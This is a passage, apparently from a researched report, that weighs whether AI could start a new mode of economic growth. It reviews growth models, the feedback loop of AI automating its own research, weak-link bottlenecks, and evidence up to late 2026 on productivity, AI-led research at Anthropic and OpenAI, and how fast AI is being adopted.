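where β is the percentage by which output rises when capital, including machine workers, rises by 1 percent. The first term measures how much technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. If both terms together exceed 1, doubling all investment more than doubles output, which pays for a more than doubled investment next time. Estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that the first term is about 0.32 for the American economy. Growth therefore accelerates if β is above 0.68. While people do most of the work, β is only capital's share of output, about a third, and the sum falls well short. If machines could do everything and land earned a twentieth of output, β would be 0.95, and growth would accelerate even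 though ideas were getting harder to find.

Some researchers study a smaller loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and so provide more AI labour for the next round. The outcome depends mainly on r, the number of times software performance doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 0.5, an initial doubling of effort yields half a doubling of software. That adds half a doubling of effort, which yields a quarter of a doubling of software, and so on. The gains never total more than one doubling of software, which is a level effect. If r is above 1, each round's gain is larger than the last.

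*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a period in which people did the research with growing supplies of computing power and data.

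To qualify, machine intelligence would have to become more efficient as well as better at research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements in what each AI system can do from efficiency improvements, which let the same chips run more copies. Efficiency gains are like population growth for AI labour. Without them, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and growth fades, as it does with a constant human population when φ is below 1.

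A self-sustaining loop in AI research would not guarantee one in the economy. The value of r is several times higher for AI software than for productivity in general, where it is 0.32. Suppose automated researchers multiplied the effort going into ordinary technology a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. At 0.32, general productivity would eventually rise by 3.2 doublings, or roughly ninefold. That would transform living standards, but it would become a growth mode only if it fed back into still more research.

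The loop could also weaken as some inputs run short, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers three of them. If AI agents can do only parts of the research process, human labour becomes scarce. If better models need proportionally more computing power for experiments, chips become scarce. Training also needs data, which may not grow as fast as the number of researchers.

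Links between fields can make up for some of these shortages. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which innovation in one field helps research in others. They find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. For example, if doubling the supply of AI labour yields 0.6 doublings of software performance and 0.5 doublings of chip performance, neither field's gains could sustain themselves alone. Together they yield 1.1 doublings of AI labour, so each round is larger than the last, which a forecaster would miss by testing each field separately.

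### Copying what a machine has learned

A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly in the time a computer takes to transfer the file, whereas each person has to be taught.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has often compared how AI models and people share knowledge. He says that copies of one model can learn from different data at the same time and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. People have to put what they know into words, and a sentence conveys very little of it. If a thousand students each took a different course, none of them would know what the other 999 courses taught.

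Faster adoption is the strongest case for machine intelligence under the fourth criterion, but it is weaker than it looks. In the earlier model of adoption lags, eliminating a 45-year lag raises growth from 2.8 to 10 percent a year, less than a fourfold increase. Much of the lag would also remain. Weights are only a design for labour, so a firm that copies them would still have to pay for chips to run the model. It would also have to reorganise its work around AI, as factory owners did for electricity. Companies can also keep their weights secret more easily than a technique that others can observe.

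The effect can be larger in Buera and Oberfield's model, where growth is proportional to 1/(1 − β) and β now measures how fully an idea carries over into the next inventor's work. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 makes growth five times as fast. A jump as large as that from farming to industry would need a β above 0.99. Machines that share weights might come close to that among themselves. But a β near 1 requires the next discovery to improve in proportion to the skill that was copied, and copying the skill perfectly doesn't guarantee this.

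By 2022 Hanson doubted that his own preferred scenario fitted the pattern of earlier speedups, because better diffusion of innovations would not be its main source of growth. The scenario involves emulations, which he earlier called uploads. These are computer simulations of particular human brains, accurate enough to do any mental work the original person could do. In his growth model, general technology improves by 1 percent a year both before and after machine minds arrive, so the rapid growth comes from manufactured labour and cheap hardware rather than from innovations spreading faster.

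One reply is that copying an emulated engineer a million times also spreads everything she knows. That would count as diffusion under a loose description but as more workers under a narrower one. Whether copied weights are a new form of inheritance under the fifth criterion also depends on the wording.

### The tasks that machines cannot do

Many economists doubt that any of these mechanisms would speed up the economy much while some essential work still needed people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents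 Jones's essay as a reason to expect only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the argument into a model. A machine or a person can do each task, but the economy needs every task. Their key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, unlimited amounts of some tasks still leave total output finite. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *x* of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

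(1 / (1 − *x*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, while Jones and Tonetti suppose that mental work a machine could take over accounts for a third.

| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Their preferred value for σ is 0.3, which implies that automating mental work would raise output by less than 20 percent. This calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it assumes that displaced workers produce nothing. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, output would rise by nearly 80 percent. Either way, the gain is a one-time increase that less than doubles output. Even if machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks, output would rise only 3.6-fold under the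 same formula.

Jones and Tonetti support the argument with American history. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened, even though machines would have kept getting better at the tasks they already did. They relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated by each date, which they call a "heroic measurement". The results are fragile, since if businesses automated tasks at half the measured pace, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

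They then run the model forward with automation speeding up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

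The slow case still eventually satisfies the test for a growth mode. When the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth per person settles at

Φ × *n* / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the loop between output, ideas and automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for American business as a whole. With population growth of 1 percent a year, this gives 19 percent, nearly ten times the present rate. Since Φ is so close to 1, small errors matter a great deal. A value of 0.9 would give 9 percent, and 0.97 would give 32 percent. The changeover would take far longer than a human lifetime, so it would resemble the slow transition in Hanson's CES fit more than a sudden takeoff.

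If people must always do some tasks, there is no new mode, because growth rises for a while and then falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5 percent a year. Hanson's model gives a very different result for nearly the same case. When he left some jobs to people, because customers might value being served by a human, growth fell only from 45 to 31 percent. The difference comes largely from σ, the elasticity of substitution. Hanson's production formula sets it to 1, so machines can make up for scarce human services by producing more of everything else. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 makes this much harder.

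Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that σ stops mattering once no weak link depends on human labour. The blogger expects robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones expects people to keep some jobs for decades, such as caring for a confused patient overnight or rewiring an old building. The blogger doubts that growth depends on people doing any such task, and thinks energy is a more likely limit. On this view, the disagreement is mainly about when robots will be able to do such work. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously they take weak links.

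Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce inputs and a preference for human-made goods. They criticize many objectors for not saying how much growth their bottleneck would permit. A bottleneck that held growth to 20 percent a year would still allow a new mode. They take regulation more seriously, but think it would have to be lasting and global to prevent explosive growth. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and caution against putting much confidence in that figure.

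A participant in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, gives a reason for caution about all of these models. Economists choose their simplifying assumptions to suit an economy that behaves roughly like the present one, whereas ten years of growth at 20 percent would bring as much progress as about 90 years at the usual 2 percent. This applies particularly to σ, which economists have estimated from an economy in which people did much of the work. Nobody can measure how it would behave if machines did nearly everything.

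Growth figures may not show for a long time whether machine intelligence qualifies as a distinct mode of growth. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, the economy follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people permanently keep 3 percent of them.

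## How AI measured up to each criterion by late 2026

No official growth figure up to November 2026 shows a break with the past. Growth could look ordinary for decades even if a new mode had begun, so evidence from how AI companies do their research and how other firms use AI also matters. Most measurements of AI research come from the companies that sell AI, and nobody outside those companies has checked them.

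### Output and productivity

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1 percent that year and 3.4 percent in 2027, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At these rates the world economy would double every 20 to 23 years. All three rates are below the 3.7 percent average for 2000 to 2019.

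AI already affects these figures, mainly because companies are building so much equipment for it. The IMF attributed its slightly higher forecast largely to investment in AI infrastructure, which offset some of the damage from war in the Middle East and expensive oil. It raised its forecasts for countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia. According to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*, the IMF saw growth shifting towards countries that benefit from demand for AI, rather than the world economy simply slowing or accelerating. But a new data centre adds to output in the year it is built, whether or not its computers later make anyone more productive.

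Any effect of AI on productivity should appear early in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies operate. The table shows growth in output per hour worked in American businesses outside farming, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau's revised figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, and the rest come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

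| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, so workers are about 5 percent more productive than they would have been at the old rate. But growth slowed after 2024, while AI was spreading. Productivity also grew slightly faster in the late 1990s than it has since 2019, at 2.43 percent a year on the figures Crafts used, and that speedup did not last.

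Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but a single quarter shows very little about whether growth has accelerated, partly because the estimates are revised. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, and the Bureau later raised it to 2.1. That revision of 0.7 percentage points is as large as the whole difference between the two business cycles.

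Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a 2026 working paper, whose results appear in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

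Nothing in the current record comes close to meeting this criterion, which requires world product to grow several times as fast as it does now through several doublings. If we take Davidson's 30 percent a year as the cutoff, five years at that rate would cover nearly two doublings and would be hard to explain as a boom or a recovery.

Still, the record doesn't rule out that a changeover has just begun. In Hanson's worked example, the first noticeable sign is growth of 3.2 percent instead of 3 percent. The IMF raised its 2027 forecast by the same 0.2 percentage points between April and October, in large part because of construction.

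### How strong the loop in AI research is

In September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and eight co-authors published the most explicit estimate of the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In this loop, better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more effort yields better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of these three links. If it is above 1, progress speeds up even when the number of researchers and supply of computing power stay fixed.

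Capability here means a model's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmark tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of capability.

| Link | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to efficiency | 1% more effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency | Effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year |
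| Efficiency to capability | Each 1% gain adds 0.065 index points | Scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power |
| Capability to research effort | Unknown; 15% per index point would be enough | – |

The 15 percent follows from the other two estimates. If a discovery makes training 1 percent more efficient, the next model scores 0.065 points higher. If each point adds about 15 percent to research effort, effort rises by 1 percent. That makes training another 1 percent more efficient, and the cycle continues on its own.

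Cunningham and his co-authors compared two of Anthropic's Claude models to see how close the real loop is to this threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself. It was then unclear whether such tools made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

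At 9 percent, each round of improvement is a little over half as large as the one before, so an initial gain of 1 percent grows to a little over 2 percent and stops. This is a level effect. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

The true figure may be well below 9 percent. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it covers only the part of research that people do. If people account for a third of research costs and computing power for the rest, making the people four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, which works out to 3 percent per point.

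The figure may also be higher for the newest models, because 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the last eight points had brought all of the gain and the first eight none, the recent figure would be 19 percent, above the threshold. Some evidence suggests the link is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

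The threshold is uncertain too. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year dates from 2024 and covers only one stage of training. A newer estimate for the whole process is tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent and reverse the conclusion. But a tenfold rate, combined with the growth in computing power, should raise the index by about 25 points a year. The index has risen by about 15 points a year, which fits the lower estimate much better.

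It is therefore a reasonable best guess, but not a firm conclusion, that the loop is too weak. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. They currently publish almost nothing on the agents' share.

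The speed of progress can't replace these measurements. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. A company could pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, or make rapid progress without passing it, for example by tripling its spending every year.

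Even a loop above the threshold might not affect much outside AI research. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI systems improve most easily at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making a program run faster or proving a theorem. Progress on these tasks could accelerate while AI remained mediocre at work where success is harder to judge.

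For AI to create the feedback loop behind a new growth mode, it would also have to let extra output buy more labour. AI would meet this criterion if there were evidence that a 10 percent rise in output eventually brings close to a 10 percent rise in the work available from people and machines combined. So far there are only hints of this. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year, but investors fund most of their research, so the loop currently depends on expectations of future output. Opposition to construction could also slow the loop. Local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

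If firms were replacing workers with machines on a large scale, labour's share of income should fall. It fell to 53.0 percent of American business output in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But it had been falling long before anyone used coding agents, so this is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers on that scale.

### How much research AI does

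In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AL3 means that AI does large parts of a task under close direction. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

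Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

The index measures who does the work, not how much gets discovered. If the 26 percent took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster. The real gain could be larger, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude and correct its work. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

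Counts of code are even harder to interpret. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues in a note that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers became more than twice as productive, though he adds that others at METR disagree (Kwa 2026).

The overall speedup depends on how much of a researcher's time went into coding. If coding took half the time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. If it took three-quarters, the job would go 2.9 times as fast. The slower parts then limit the speed of the whole job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the main constraint at Anthropic is now the time people need to review code.

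In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own figures, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, though the supply of computing power had also grown a great deal.

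OpenAI's other figures show that the agents still depended on people. In more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures do, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

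Outsiders can do little to check claims about how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. The public therefore depends on what the companies release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy and voluntary.

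In an outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) judged that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. METR noted that this evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 staff. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it. The review came before the automation index, so it is not evidence for or against the 26 percent figure.

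Outside studies of how well AI does research give mixed results, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites two. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's ideas. Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in judging which ideas were worth pursuing and in carrying them out. A high rating for an idea is therefore weak evidence that AI could finish the project.

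METR also tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 percent speedup took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve on an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. At the estimated human cost, $10,000 would pay for a speedup of about 4 percent, roughly one average step in the contest, so the test could not have shown a large contribution.

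AI does better when the goal is clear. Cunningham and his co-authors report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Anthropic compared AI models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

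Benjamin Todd reviewed signs of acceleration in May 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He considered an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest possible signal of acceleration. Even such a bend would show only that AI models were improving faster.

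The criterion requires a change in how people find new ideas in general, so a change in AI research alone can't meet it. Independent experts would have to accept research that AI systems had planned and carried out in fields as different as chemistry and crop breeding. Research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues found halving about every 13 years, would also have to stop falling. If it kept falling, AI would only be adding research effort to an old method. Neither condition had been met by late 2026.

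### How fast AI is spreading

In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026. If adoption follows an S-curve at this pace, half of firms will use AI by about the end of 2029 and nine-tenths by about 2035. That would be quick by comparison with past technologies, which Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted an average of 45 years after their invention. But two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the survey counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as one that has reorganised all its work around AI.

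Use is also very uneven between countries. In a 2025 report, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. On average, a working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. This fits Comin and Mestieri's finding that poor countries now adopt new technologies sooner than they used to but use them much less intensively than rich countries do.

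AI models spread fastest when developers publish the weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then run them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) tracks how far these open models are behind closed ones, whose weights companies keep private. It uses ratings like those of chess players, based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. The best closed model's rating was 0.5 percent higher than the best open model's in August 2024 and 3.3 percent higher in March 2026.

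If those percentages refer to the ratings, the lead in March was about 50 points. Under the Elo formula used in chess, voters would prefer the closed model about 57 percent of the time. Open models were therefore still close behind, but the gap had widened, and this criterion requires it to narrow. Votes may also not reflect differences that matter for research, such as whether a model can finish a long task.

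The delay that matters most for growth is how long new technology takes to reach people who will build on it. Inside OpenAI, it took a few months. The median researcher there made modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay. That comes to about $150,000 over a working year, which few universities or small firms could afford for each of their researchers.

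AI would meet this criterion only if new capabilities reached researchers across many industries within months and those researchers then produced more inventions that people use. The figures for firms show that new capabilities are spreading slowly, and none of the other figures measures whether researchers are producing more of these inventions.

### Whether AI systems inherit what others learn

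The fifth criterion is the hardest to measure, and whether AI meets it depends most on the wording. If it is enough that a skill can be copied exactly without teaching, AI met it before 2026. Such copying is now routine. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and none needed separate training.

A stricter version of the criterion would require each AI model to build on what earlier models discovered at work, much as human culture accumulates across generations, without people deciding which results go into the next model. At OpenAI in September 2026, people still chose which ideas and results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is still what Müller and colleagues call a "breeder" scenario.
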